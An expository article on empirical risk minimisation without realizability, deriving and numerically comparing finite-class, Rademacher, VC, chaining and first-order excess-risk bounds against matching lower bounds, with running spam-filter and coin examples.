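# Empirical risk minimisation without realizability: excess-risk bounds, their looseness and their use

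## Risk, excess risk and learning when no hypothesis is perfect

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a learning rule that chooses, from a fixed set of candidate predictors, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. It is the basic method of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a predictor fitted to a finite sample will do on new cases. The theory is simplest when one candidate makes no errors. In most practical problems every candidate makes some, so the learner can only aim to do nearly as well as the best one.

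### The learning problem

A spam filter learns from examples, each a pair (x, y), where x is a message and y is its label, spam or not spam. The theory assumes that the n training examples are drawn independently from a probability distribution over such pairs, which the learner does not know, and that later messages come from the same distribution. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, says that the assumption of independent draws from one distribution does not always hold but is by far the most common one.

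A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. For classification, the loss is usually 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For predicting a number, it is often the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The learner chooses its predictor from a fixed set H, called the hypothesis class. H might contain all linear rules, all decision trees up to a certain depth, or all the functions that one neural network can represent as its weights vary.

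The risk L(h) of a hypothesis h is its expected loss on a new example, which for classification is its probability of error. The empirical risk L̂(h) is its average loss on the training examples, so a filter that misjudges 1,200 of 10,000 training messages has an empirical risk of 0.12. ERM outputs a hypothesis ĥ with the lowest empirical risk in H and breaks ties arbitrarily. Ordinary least squares, for example, is ERM with squared loss over the linear functions.

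The learner wants low risk but can calculate only empirical risk. For a single filter chosen before anyone looks at the data, the two are close on a large sample by the law of large numbers. This argument doesn't cover ĥ, because ERM picked it for its low empirical risk, which may be partly luck. The classical remedy is to show that empirical risk is close to risk for every hypothesis in H at once, a property called uniform convergence.

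### Excess risk and the generalisation gap

The excess risk of the learner is L(ĥ) − L*, where L* is the lowest risk of any hypothesis in H. The generalisation gap is L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ), the amount by which the training error understates the risk. People often treat the two as the same, but they can differ greatly.

Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, independent of the messages. Every classifier then has a risk of 0.5, so L* is 0.5 and every learner has an excess risk of 0. If H is rich enough to match the training labels exactly, ERM finds a hypothesis with a training error of 0 and a risk of 0.5. Its generalisation gap is therefore 0.5, although its excess risk is 0.

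In the opposite case, a learner ignores its data and always outputs the filter that lets everything through. If 40% of the mail is spam, this filter has a risk of 0.40 and a training error close to 0.40, so there is almost no gap between the two. If the best filter in H has a risk of 0.10, the excess risk is 0.30. ERM would seldom choose the let-everything-through filter on a large sample, because the best filter would have a training error near 0.10 and ERM always returns a filter with a training error at least as low as that.

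### What the remaining error consists of

Even L* may be well above what is possible. The Bayes classifier is the classifier with the lowest risk among all functions, whether or not it lies in H; for each x it predicts whichever label is more probable given x. Its risk, the Bayes risk, is the floor for every learner. The risk of ĥ therefore splits into three parts:

L(ĥ) = Bayes risk + (L* − Bayes risk) + (L(ĥ) − L*)

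The middle term is the approximation error, the added risk from restricting the choice to H. It does not depend on the sample. The last term is the excess risk, which should shrink as n grows. Terminology varies. Sutherland calls the last term the estimation error and uses "excess error" for the sum of the last two terms.

A small experiment in Sutherland's notes shows the trade-off between approximation error and excess risk. She fits polynomials of rising degree by least squares to noisy points around a cubic curve. A straight line has a mean squared error of 1.71 on the training points and 1.22 on test points. For a cubic, these fall to 0.23 and 0.34. At degree 9 the training error is 0.07 and the test error is 3.08, and at degree 14 the training error rounds to zero while the test error exceeds 778,000. The straight line has approximation error because no line can match a cubic. The class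 of degree-14 polynomials contains the true cubic, so its approximation error is zero and all of the fitted polynomial's error above the noise level is excess risk.

A bound on excess risk limits only that last term. If the best straight line predicts badly, a learner whose risk is within 0.001 of that line's risk will also predict badly.

### Label noise and misspecification

A problem is realizable when some hypothesis in H has zero risk, so L* = 0. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, call this assumption too restrictive to hold in practice. It can fail because the inputs do not determine the label or because H lacks the right function, and these two causes need different remedies.

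Weather prediction illustrates label noise. Kearns and Schapire, in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, use it as a case where the measured variables do not determine the outcome. Two mornings can have identical pressure and humidity readings, but it rains on only one of them. No function of those readings is right both times, so the Bayes risk is above zero.

Misspecification means that H does not contain the best possible predictor. Two problems show how it differs from noise. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let H consist of threshold rules, which answer "yes" when x is at least some value t. In the first problem, the true rule is a threshold at 0.3, but a faulty recorder flips each label with probability 0.1. The best threshold and the Bayes classifier both have a risk of 0.10. In the second problem, the labels are exact, and the answer is "yes" between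 0.3 and 0.9 and "no" elsewhere. The best threshold is again 0.3. It errs only when x is above 0.9, so L* is again 0.10, but the Bayes risk is now zero. Adding intervals to H would reduce L* to zero in the second problem but would not change it in the first, where only cleaner labels or more informative inputs would help.

Real problems usually mix noise and misspecification. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, describe a formula that one can picture as an alarm with two sensors, each with a hidden switch that is on with probability 0.4, independently of the other. The alarm sounds if at least one sensor fires while its switch is on. The learner sees only the sensors. If one fires, the alarm sounds with probability 0.4; if both fire, with probability 0.64. The Bayes classifier therefore predicts an alarm only when both fire, even though the formula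 is an "or". If each sensor fires half the time, independently, the Bayes risk is 0.29. If H holds only the rules "never", "sensor 1", "sensor 2" and "either sensor", the best rule follows a single sensor and has a risk of 0.34. Noise accounts for 0.29 of this L*, and misspecification for 0.05.

In agnostic learning, the analyst assumes nothing about L* and judges the learner only by its excess risk. The same analysis therefore covers noise, misspecification and any combination of the two.

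### The size of a hypothesis class

The more hypotheses H contains, the more chances there are for a poor one to look good by luck. If H is finite, one can measure its size by counting its members. For infinite classes, the standard measure is the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis.

Threshold rules, which label points "yes" to the right of a threshold and "no" to the left, have VC dimension d = 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points they cannot label the left one "yes" and the right one "no". Intervals, with "yes" inside and "no" outside, have d = 2. They can produce all four labellings of two points, but with three points they cannot label the outer two "yes" and the middle one "no". A class of 1,000 classifiers has d of at most 9, because labelling ten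 points in every possible way takes 1,024 different classifiers.

The VC dimension d can differ from the number of adjustable parameters, although the two agree for thresholds and intervals. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the standard example. The sine curves sin(αx) have a single parameter α, but they can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every way, so their VC dimension is infinite. The difference matters because the central theorem of the field, which Sterkenburg also sets out, is that ERM for binary classification learns a class to any accuracy, whatever the distribution, exactly when d is finite.

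ERM is a proper learner, meaning its output is always in H. An improper learner may output any function, but its risk is still compared with L*. For example, it may output a majority vote over three intervals. If the intervals run from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3 and from 0 to 3, the vote answers "yes" on two separate stretches of the line, which no single interval can do. This extra freedom can help. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) proves that proper learners, including ERM, are suboptimal for some classes when L* is small. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) then gives an improper learner that is optimal up to a constant factor.

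### Guarantees before the data and certificates after

No learner can succeed on every sample, since an unlucky draw may misrepresent the distribution. Bounds therefore come with a confidence parameter δ and fail with probability at most δ over the draw of the sample. With δ = 0.05, the bound holds with probability at least 95%.

Successful learning is usually defined by a guarantee stated before the data are seen. In Sutherland's *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (2025), an algorithm agnostically learns H if there is a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution and every n of at least m(ε, δ), the excess risk exceeds ε with probability less than δ. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", with δ for "probably" and ε for "approximately". Computer scientists tend to ask how many examples suffice for a given error, and statisticians how much error remains for a given n, but Sutherland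 notes that the two questions are equivalent.

Such a guarantee is useful for planning how much data to collect, but less useful to someone who already has a trained classifier and wants to know how often it will be wrong. Sterkenburg points out that these guarantees describe the reliability of the method before sampling and, strictly, imply nothing about the particular hypothesis it produces. Someone with a trained classifier needs a certificate, which is an upper bound on that classifier's risk, such as 0.14, calculated after training. The certificate's δ still refers to the procedure, much as the confidence level of a confidence interval does. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of samples would lead to a false certificate, and we can't tell from the calculation whether our sample is one of them.

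A certificate requires a computable bound, one that can be calculated from the data and known quantities without knowing the distribution. A bound of the form "L* plus 0.05" is not computable in this sense, because nobody observes L*. This usage is unrelated to computability theory, the study of what a Turing machine can calculate. A separate line of work covers learners that must be Turing-computable functions, and Sterkenburg judges that this restriction does not substantially change the basic results.

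A bound can also be correct and computable but useless, and it is called vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. For example, a bound of 62% on a two-class classifier's error rate on new cases is vacuous, because guessing with a fair coin has an expected error rate of 50%.

### Where the agnostic formulation came from

The theory started from the realizable case. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (Chervonenkis, 2015) describes the problem as it stood in autumn 1962. A teacher classifies the training points with one of N known rules, and the machine strikes out every rule that disagrees with the teacher. When no rule is perfect, this procedure breaks down because it may strike out all of them. Choosing the rule with the fewest training errors avoids this problem. According to *Alexey Ya. Chervonenkis*, Chervonenkis and Vapnik began working in 1971 on applying uniform convergence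 to methods that minimise the number of training errors. Their *Theory of Pattern Recognition* presented the theory in Russian in 1974, and a German translation appeared in 1979.

The subject began a second time, in computer science, when Leslie Valiant introduced the PAC model in 1984. His model also assumed realizability, with a target function from a known class labelling every example. In 1992 David Haussler used decision theory and uniform convergence to generalise the model, so that the learner aimed for a loss close to the lowest in the class. Michael Kearns and colleagues adopted most of Haussler's framework and studied the computing time that learning requires. They trace the word "agnostic" to a conversation that Kearns and his co-author Robert Schapire had with Sally Goldman and Ron Rivest. The word means that the designer has given up the belief that nature has a simple explanation.

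Kearns and colleagues distinguished the class that contains the learner's output from a "touchstone" class that sets the standard, which is the distinction behind proper and improper learning. In what they called the agnostic PAC model, an arbitrary function still determines each label, so realizability can fail through misspecification but not through noise. Current definitions instead allow any joint distribution of inputs and labels. Both versions assume independent examples. They also gave evidence that agnostic learning is computationally intractable even for simple classes such as conjunctions of yes-or-no variables. Excess-risk bounds don't address that problem and only describe how good the empirical minimiser is once somebody has found it.

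### A running example

We can compare different bounds by evaluating them with the same numbers. Let H contain 1,000 classifiers, all fixed before anyone sees the data, and let n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and L* = 0.10.

The best classifier will make about 1,000 training errors, with a standard deviation of 30. Suppose that each of the other 999 classifiers has a risk of 0.11 and that all the classifiers err independently of one another. Each of the 999 will then make 1,100 errors on average. Any particular one is unlikely to make fewer errors than the best classifier, but the chance that at least one does is about one half. When that happens, ERM selects one of the 999 and has an excess risk of 0.01. If they all have a risk of 0.12 instead, the chance falls below 1%. Real classifiers tend to err on the same examples, which usually makes this kind of mistaken selection rarer. Still, a bound that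 holds for every distribution and every class of 1,000 classifiers must cover the independent case, so with these numbers it cannot guarantee an excess risk below 0.01.

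## The classical bound from uniform convergence

The classical argument guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.046 in the running example, where no general bound can go below 0.01. The argument starts from an inequality that holds for any class, then uses probability to bound how much training errors can differ from risks.

### Twice the largest gap

Let h* be a hypothesis in H with risk L*. Like most textbooks, Sutherland adds and subtracts the two training errors to write the excess risk of ERM as a sum of three differences:

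L(ĥ) − L(h*) = [L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ)] + [L̂(ĥ) − L̂(h*)] + [L̂(h*) − L(h*)]

The middle difference is never positive, because no hypothesis in H has a lower training error than ĥ. Let t be the largest gap between risk and training error over H. The other two differences each compare one hypothesis's risk with its own training error, so each is at most t. The excess risk is therefore at most 2t.

Suppose t is 0.02 and L* is 0.10. The best filter then has a training error of at most 0.12. A filter with a risk of 0.15 has a training error of at least 0.13, so ERM cannot choose it. This reasoning doesn't require L* to be zero, so it applies in the agnostic case.

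### A finite class

For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between empirical and true risk. The probability that an average of n independent losses between 0 and 1 differs from its expectation by more than t is at most 2exp(−2nt²). With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.0136 with probability at least 1 − δ = 0.95.

The inequality doesn't apply directly to ĥ. Since ERM used all the examples to choose ĥ, its losses on those examples are not independent. The remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that any hypothesis in H has a gap above t is therefore at most 2|H|exp(−2nt²), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Setting this equal to δ, solving for t and doubling gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

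L(ĥ) − L* ≤ √(2 ln(2|H|/δ) / n)

In the running example, ln(2|H|/δ) is 10.6, so the largest gap is at most 0.023 and the excess risk at most 0.046. Since L* is 0.10, at least 95% of samples lead ERM to a classifier with risk at most 0.146. The size of H matters little because it enters through a logarithm. If H had a million classifiers, the bound would rise only to 0.059. The sample size matters more, but halving the bound takes four times as much data.

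Some of the slack is easy to remove. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, counts only the harmful deviations, where some hypothesis looks better than it is or the best hypothesis, h*, looks worse than it is. That lowers the bound from 0.046 to 0.045. Reserving half of δ for h*, which is a single fixed hypothesis and needs no union bound, lowers it to 0.037. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for losses as variable as a fair coin flip, but the loss of a classifier that errs 10% of the time varies less. Bounds that improve when L* is small exploit this lower variance.

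The union bound has a deeper weakness because it adds up the failure probabilities as if no two hypotheses ever failed together. Sutherland illustrates how loose this makes the bound with a neural network stored in 100 megabytes. The class of all such networks is finite, with 2 to the power of 800 million members. To guarantee an excess risk of 0.2 with a probability of only one half, the bound requires about 28 billion examples. If one weight changes by 0.00001, the union bound counts the result as a separate hypothesis, although the two networks make nearly the same errors.

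The bound is far smaller in the realizable case, which lecture notes by Barik and Dey (2025) work through. When some hypothesis is perfect, ERM returns one with no training errors. A hypothesis with risk above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nε). By the union bound, the probability that any such hypothesis makes no training errors is at most |H|exp(−nε). Setting this equal to δ gives ε = ln(|H|/δ)/n, which is about 0.001 for 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples. The logarithms in the two bounds are almost equal, so the 46-fold difference comes from the square root in the uniform convergence bound.

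### A second sample and random signs

If H is infinite, the finite-class bound is infinite too. Although there are infinitely many threshold rules, they can label n distinct points in only n + 1 ways. The union bound can't be applied directly to these labellings instead of the hypotheses, because risk depends on points outside the sample, and two thresholds that agree on every training point can have different risks.

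The standard way round this is to imagine a second sample of n examples from the same distribution, often called a ghost sample, which is used only in the proof. *Rademacher Complexity* (Sutherland, 2025) goes through the steps. The risk of h equals its average error over all possible second samples, so on average the largest gap between risk and training error is no greater than the largest gap between the errors on the two samples. The gap between the two samples can be larger because the hypothesis that attains it may depend on both.

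Swapping any training example with its paired ghost example doesn't change the probabilities. We can therefore toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap it, which multiplies that pair's contribution by a random sign, +1 or −1. This step, called symmetrisation, shows that the expected gap is at most twice a quantity that involves one sample and n random signs.

That quantity is a Rademacher complexity. For classifiers that output +1 or −1, the Rademacher complexity of H on points x₁, …, xₙ is

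R(H) = average over random signs σ of max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best hypothesis in H can match random labels. A class with one member has complexity 0, because a fixed classifier matches half of the random labels on average. A class that can produce every labelling of the sample has complexity 1. A value of 0.1 means that the best hypothesis matches 55% of random labels on average. The definition involves only the sample and artificial coin flips, so one can estimate it from data.

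The last ingredient is McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function that no single example can change by much. Replacing one of the n examples changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, so the gap stays close to its average. The factor of two from symmetrisation cancels, because a 0-or-1 loss varies half as much as an output of +1 or −1. The Rademacher bound then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

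L(ĥ) − L* ≤ E[R(H)] + √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

where E denotes the average over samples. The bound charges for the richness of H only once, since h* does not depend on the data. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.027.

For threshold rules, we can calculate the complexity almost exactly. A threshold's score against random ±1 labels is the sum of the labels to its right minus the sum of those to its left. The best score is on average twice the expected maximum of an n-step random walk. Dividing by n gives a complexity of about 1.6/√n. At n = 10,000 this is 0.016, which makes the whole bound 0.043.

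Rademacher complexity can also be small when the number of parameters is large. Suppose the scores are linear, w·x, with weight vectors of length at most B and inputs of length at most C. The largest average product of the scores and random signs σᵢ is then B/n times the length of Σσᵢxᵢ. The cross terms in its squared length cancel on average, so the complexity is at most BC/√n, whatever the number of features. This limit on the complexity of the scores leads to a bound for smooth losses such as the logistic loss, but not directly for the number of classification errors, because a tiny change in a score can change the predicted class.

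### Counting labellings

For classification errors, the classical method is to count labellings. A class that can label the sample in N ways has a Rademacher complexity of at most √(2 ln N / n). The proof resembles that of the finite-class bound, with labellings in place of hypotheses. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, notes that counting gives no useful bound if N is 2ⁿ, the number of all possible labellings. The bound on the gap is then about 1.2, but the gap can never exceed 1.

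The growth function of H is the largest number of labellings that H can produce on any n points. For thresholds it is n + 1. For intervals it is n(n + 1)/2 + 1, so they can label ten points in 56 of the 1,024 possible ways. Sauer's lemma generalises these examples to any H with VC dimension d, whose growth function is at most the number of ways to choose d or fewer points out of n. When n is at least d, this number is at most (en/d)ᵈ, where e ≈ 2.718. The growth function doubles with each added point until n reaches d, and then grows no faster than a polynomial.

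The proof uses the fact that the number of ways H can label a set of points is at most the number of subsets it shatters, meaning subsets that it can label in every possible way. For a point x that H can label both ways, we can split H into the hypotheses that label x "yes" and those that label it "no". The two halves produce different labellings, so the number of labellings from H is the sum of the numbers from each half. By induction, each half shatters at least as many subsets as it has labellings. If both halves shatter the same subset T, adding their counts of shattered subsets counts T twice. But H then also shatters T together with x, which neither half shatters, and this extra subset offsets the double counting. No shattered subset has more than d points, so the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets with d or fewer points.

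Putting Sauer's lemma into the Rademacher bound gives the VC bound. For n of at least d, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ √((2d/n)(ln(n/d) + 1)) + √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

Every quantity on the right-hand side is known before anyone collects data, and nothing there depends on the distribution.

### A linear classifier with 100 features

A linear classifier adds up weighted features and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a cut-off. With 100 features, the class of such classifiers has VC dimension 101, one for each weight and one for the cut-off. On any 10,000 points, the class can produce at most about 10²⁴⁵ of the roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ possible labellings.

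For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term of the VC bound is 0.336 and the second is 0.027, so the excess risk is at most 0.363. If the best linear classifier has a risk of 0.10, ERM's risk is at most 0.463, barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing, even with 99 examples for each unit of VC dimension. The bound on ERM's risk reaches 0.5 at about 7,940 examples, and is vacuous for smaller samples. Guaranteeing an excess risk of at most 0.05 takes about 920,000 examples.

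Textbook sample-size formulas can be even looser because they come from simplified algebra. Sutherland gives a sufficient condition: n is at least (8/ε²) times the larger of ln(2/δ) and 4d ln(32d/ε²). For the same classifier and an excess risk of 0.05, this formula gives about 18 million examples. Solving the original inequality numerically is therefore better for planning a data set.

### Removing the logarithm

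The factor ln(n/d) in the VC bound comes from the method of proof. For thresholds at n = 10,000, counting labellings bounds the Rademacher complexity by 0.043, while the random-walk calculation gives 0.016 and has no logarithmic factor. The counting bound is larger because it treats all 10,001 labellings as unrelated, even though moving a threshold past one point changes only one label.

Chaining accounts for such near-duplicates. It picks a few hypotheses that roughly represent the whole class, then a larger set that represents it more finely, and so on. Each hypothesis is then a rough representative plus a series of corrections, and at each stage the possible corrections become more numerous but smaller. The number of representatives needed at a given fineness is a covering number. For a class of VC dimension d, a theorem of David Haussler implies that the covering number at distance r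 is at most (C/r) to the power Cd for some constant C, regardless of the sample size.

*Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2022) shows how the logarithm disappears. At stage k, the corrections have size about 2⁻ᵏ and the logarithm of their number is proportional to kd, so the finite-set bound for that stage is proportional to 2⁻ᵏ√(kd/n). The sum of 2⁻ᵏ√k over all stages is about 1.35, so the total is proportional to √(d/n). In *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization*, Balázs, Szepesvári and György (2018) apply the technique directly to excess risk, with an integral over scales in place of the sum. Their version also covers unbounded losses, such as squared error with Gaussian noise.

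For binary classification, the sharpest result of this kind appears in Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, who credit its development to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Talagrand, Haussler and Long. There is a universal constant c such that ERM's excess risk is at least cu with probability at most exp(−(nu² − d)) whenever nu² exceeds d. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for u gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

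L(ĥ) − L* ≤ c √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The theorem doesn't give a value for c, and the explicit constants from chaining are large. *Bounding the expectation of the supremum of an empirical process* (2014) compares two bounds on the expected largest gap. Both contain the factor σ√(d/n), where σ is at most 1 and limits the spread of the losses. The bound with a logarithm multiplies this factor by about 2.8√(ln n), which is 8.6 at n = 10,000. The chained bound multiplies it by 72√(ln(4e²/σ)), which is at least 132. With these constants, the chained bound is smaller only when n has more than 900 digits. Chaining therefore shows how excess risk scales with d and n, but the bound with the logarithm is better for numerical guarantees.

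### Why the rate falls from 1/n to 1/√n

No refinement of the proof can restore the 1/n rate of the realizable case, as an example with a coin shows. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and H contains two hypotheses, "always heads" and "always tails". The better hypothesis has a risk of 1/2 − ε, and the other has an excess risk of 2ε. ERM predicts whichever side came up more often in the n training flips.

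The coin's bias shifts the expected number of heads away from n/2 by nε, while the standard deviation of the number of heads is about √n/2. The majority is therefore reliable only when nε is well above √n/2, which requires n to be well above 1/(4ε²). With ε = 0.01, ERM needs about 6,800 flips to choose correctly with 95% probability. In a realizable problem, by contrast, a single mistake eliminates a wrong hypothesis. If that hypothesis has a risk of 0.02, the same excess risk as in the coin problem, 149 examples are enough to eliminate it with 95% probability. Halving the excess risk doubles the number of examples needed in the realizable problem and quadruples the number of flips needed in the coin problem.

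The expected excess risk is 2ε times the probability of a wrong majority. It is small when ε is tiny, because choosing the wrong side then adds almost no risk, and when ε is large, because ERM then seldom chooses wrongly. For a given n, it peaks when ε is about 0.376/√n. At that bias, ERM chooses the wrong side 23% of the time, and its expected excess risk is 0.17/√n. For 10,000 flips, the worst bias is 0.0038 and the expected excess risk is 0.0017.

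If the two biases are equally likely beforehand, no rule can do better in this problem than the majority vote. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) note that Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and Hans Simon, had already observed that learning takes many more examples when L* is above zero.

The worst bias shrinks as n grows, so the lower bound uses a different coin at each sample size. For a coin with a fixed bias, the probability of a wrong majority falls exponentially in n. Hanneke and Moran (2026) prove that for a fixed distribution the best achievable excess risk falls faster than 1/√n for every class with finite VC dimension.

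### The matching lower bound

The lower bound for a class H of VC dimension d uses d points that H shatters, with a separate coin attached to each. Because H shatters the points, it contains every combination of guesses about the coins, and learning about one coin reveals nothing about the others. Each point appears in about n/d examples, so replacing n by n/d in the single-coin result gives an expected excess risk of about 0.17√(d/n).

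Kontorovich and Pinelis prove that 0.16997 is the exact constant for this problem as n/d grows, and that the formula is already accurate at rather small values of n/d. For every class of VC dimension d and every learner, some distribution makes the learner's expected excess risk at least about this large. ERM's worst case on the d-coin problem approaches the same value, so ERM is essentially optimal there. Other classes of the same dimension may be harder, and the exact worst-case constant over all of them is unknown.

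A large average excess risk could come from rare, very large values, so lower bounds on probabilities are also useful. An earlier theorem says that for every learner there is a distribution on which the excess risk exceeds √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 1/64. Kontorovich and Pinelis raise that probability to 0.238 when n/d is at least 12.8. They also correct a textbook that gave 1/8 in place of 320, although its proof yields 512. Hanneke and colleagues point out that a lower bound of the same order also applies to improper learners. So in the agnostic case, no learner can improve on ERM by more than a constant factor in a guarantee that depends only on d, n and δ.

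For the linear classifier with 100 features, the upper and lower bounds compare as follows.

| Examples | VC bound on excess risk (δ = 0.05) | Expected excess risk that no learner can avoid on every distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.0054 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.048 | 0.0017 |

The VC bound is 17 times the lower bound in the first row and 28 times in the last, and the ratio grows because of the logarithm. Most of the difference comes from the constants and the logarithm, and a small part arises because the VC bound holds with 95% probability while the lower bound concerns an average. No distribution-free guarantee can fall below the right-hand column, so at 10,000 examples a better proof could improve the VC bound at most about twentyfold.

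### Which classes ERM can learn

The upper and lower bounds together show exactly which classes are learnable. For binary classification with the 0-or-1 loss, the following statements are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- Uniform convergence holds for H, at a rate that does not depend on the distribution.
- ERM agnostically learns H.
- Some learner agnostically learns H.
- ERM learns H in the realizable case.
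- Some learner learns H in the realizable case.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David call this the fundamental theorem of statistical learning in their textbook. Most of the proof follows from earlier results. Finite VC dimension gives uniform convergence by the VC bound, and uniform convergence gives agnostic learning by ERM through the factor-two argument. Since ERM is itself a learner, its success means that some learner succeeds, and a learner that succeeds on every distribution also succeeds on the realizable ones.

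A class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable even in the realizable case. For every n, such a class shatters some set of 2n points. Suppose the points in this set are equally likely and are labelled by fair coin flips. Some hypothesis in H matches all the labels, so the problem is realizable. A learner with n examples sees at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the rest. Its expected risk, averaged over the labellings, is therefore at least 1/4, so it is at least 1/4 for some labelling. From this, Sutherland derives that the learner's risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

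The theorem implies that if ERM cannot learn a class of binary classifiers from a number of examples fixed in advance for all distributions, no other learner can. The sine curves sin(αx) form one such class. The impossibility applies only to guarantees that cover all distributions, because the bad labelling depends on both n and the learner. With a class of infinite VC dimension, a learner may still approach L* on every distribution, at a speed that depends on the distribution.

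## Bounds that depend on the error of the best hypothesis

The coins behind the √(d/n) lower bound are almost fair, so even the best hypothesis in that problem errs nearly half the time. Most useful classifiers err far less often. If the best spam filter errs on 1% of messages, ERM should come closer to that error rate than in the worst case, and when the best hypothesis makes no errors (L* = 0), the excess risk falls as 1/n rather than 1/√n. Bounds that contain L*, called first-order or optimistic bounds, cover the cases between these extremes.

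### Small risk means small variance

The loss of a classifier h on a new example is 1 with probability L(h) and 0 otherwise, so its variance is L(h)(1 − L(h)), which is at most L(h). On 10,000 examples, the number of errors has a standard deviation of 50 if L(h) is 0.5, 30 if it is 0.10 and about 10 if it is 0.01.

Bernstein's inequality replaces the worst-case variance in Hoeffding's with the actual variance V. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give a convenient form, which they derive from the closely related inequality of Bennett. For a hypothesis fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

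L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √(2V ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ) / (3n)

The same bound holds for deviations in the other direction. For large samples the first term dominates, and it is 2√V times the bound from Hoeffding's inequality. If V is zero, only the 1/n term remains.

To bound the excess risk of ERM over a finite class, we apply the union bound as before and write Λ for ln(2|H|/δ). Since V is at most the risk, the three-part decomposition from the classical argument now gives

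L(ĥ) − L* ≤ √(2L(ĥ)Λ/n) + √(2L*Λ/n) + 2Λ/(3n)

The unknown L(ĥ) appears on both sides. On the right it is under a square root, so a large L(ĥ) would make the left side exceed the right. Solving the quadratic inequality for √L(ĥ) and rounding up the constants gives

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ √(8L*Λ/n) + 4Λ/n

In the running example, the first term is 0.029 and the second adds 0.004, compared with 0.046 for the classical bound. The simplification loosens the bound slightly, since solving numerically with the exact variances gives 0.030. Reserving half of δ for h* lowers this to 0.024, which removes most of the classical bound's slack above the floor of 0.01.

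The next table evaluates the simplified formula for 1,000 classifiers and δ = 0.05.

| L* | Bound at n = 10,000 | Bound at n = 1,000,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0042 | 0.000042 | 100-fold |
| 0.001 | 0.0072 | 0.00033 | 21-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.00096 | 14-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.0030 | 11-fold |

A hundred times more data reduces a 1/n bound a hundredfold and a 1/√n bound tenfold. The two terms are equal when nL* = 2Λ, which here means the best classifier makes about 21 errors on the training sample on average. With fewer expected errors, the bound behaves much as it does in the realizable case. For any fixed L* above zero, the 1/√n term eventually becomes the larger one as n grows.

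The bound can also be written as a 1/n guarantee against a slightly weaker target. The first term is at most 0.1L* + 20Λ/n, so the risk of ERM is at most 1.1L* + 24Λ/n. Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning*, argue that this form is often more useful. If the best filter errs on 1% of messages, they would prefer a guarantee of 1.1% plus a term of order 1/n to one of 1% plus a term of order 1/√n. In the running example the two forms give nearly the same limit on the risk, 0.135 and 0.133, because one is derived from the other. But Devale and colleagues prove that a learner can reach a 1/n rate against (1 + λ)L*, for a fixed λ above zero, for every class of finite VC dimension. The coin problem shows that this rate is not always possible against L* itself, even with only two hypotheses.

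A small L* helps ERM because any classifier with a risk close to L* also errs rarely, so its loss has small variance. A small variance for h* alone would not be enough. With losses other than 0 or 1, a hypothesis can have a high risk and no variance, for example if its loss is always 0.5. Maurer and Pontil describe a problem where the best hypothesis has zero variance but the excess risk of ERM cannot fall faster than 1/√n. A rule that also penalises the sample variance achieves 1/n there. More generally, *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) derives an excess risk of order σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in loss between ĥ and h*. Noise conditions can make σ small even when L* is large.

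### The remaining gap for VC classes

For a class of VC dimension d, Hanneke and colleagues state the corresponding bound for ERM, which they derive from a 2001 result by Li, Long and Srinivasan. There is a universal constant C such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ C [ √(L*(d ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ)) / n) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

The matching lower bound covers all learners, including improper ones. For every learner there are a class of dimension d and a distribution with the given L* on which, with probability at least δ, the excess risk is at least

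c [ √(L*(d + ln(1/δ)) / n) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

for another universal constant c. It goes back to work by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi in the 1990s, although Mathiasen and colleagues note that one has to combine several of their results to get it in this form.

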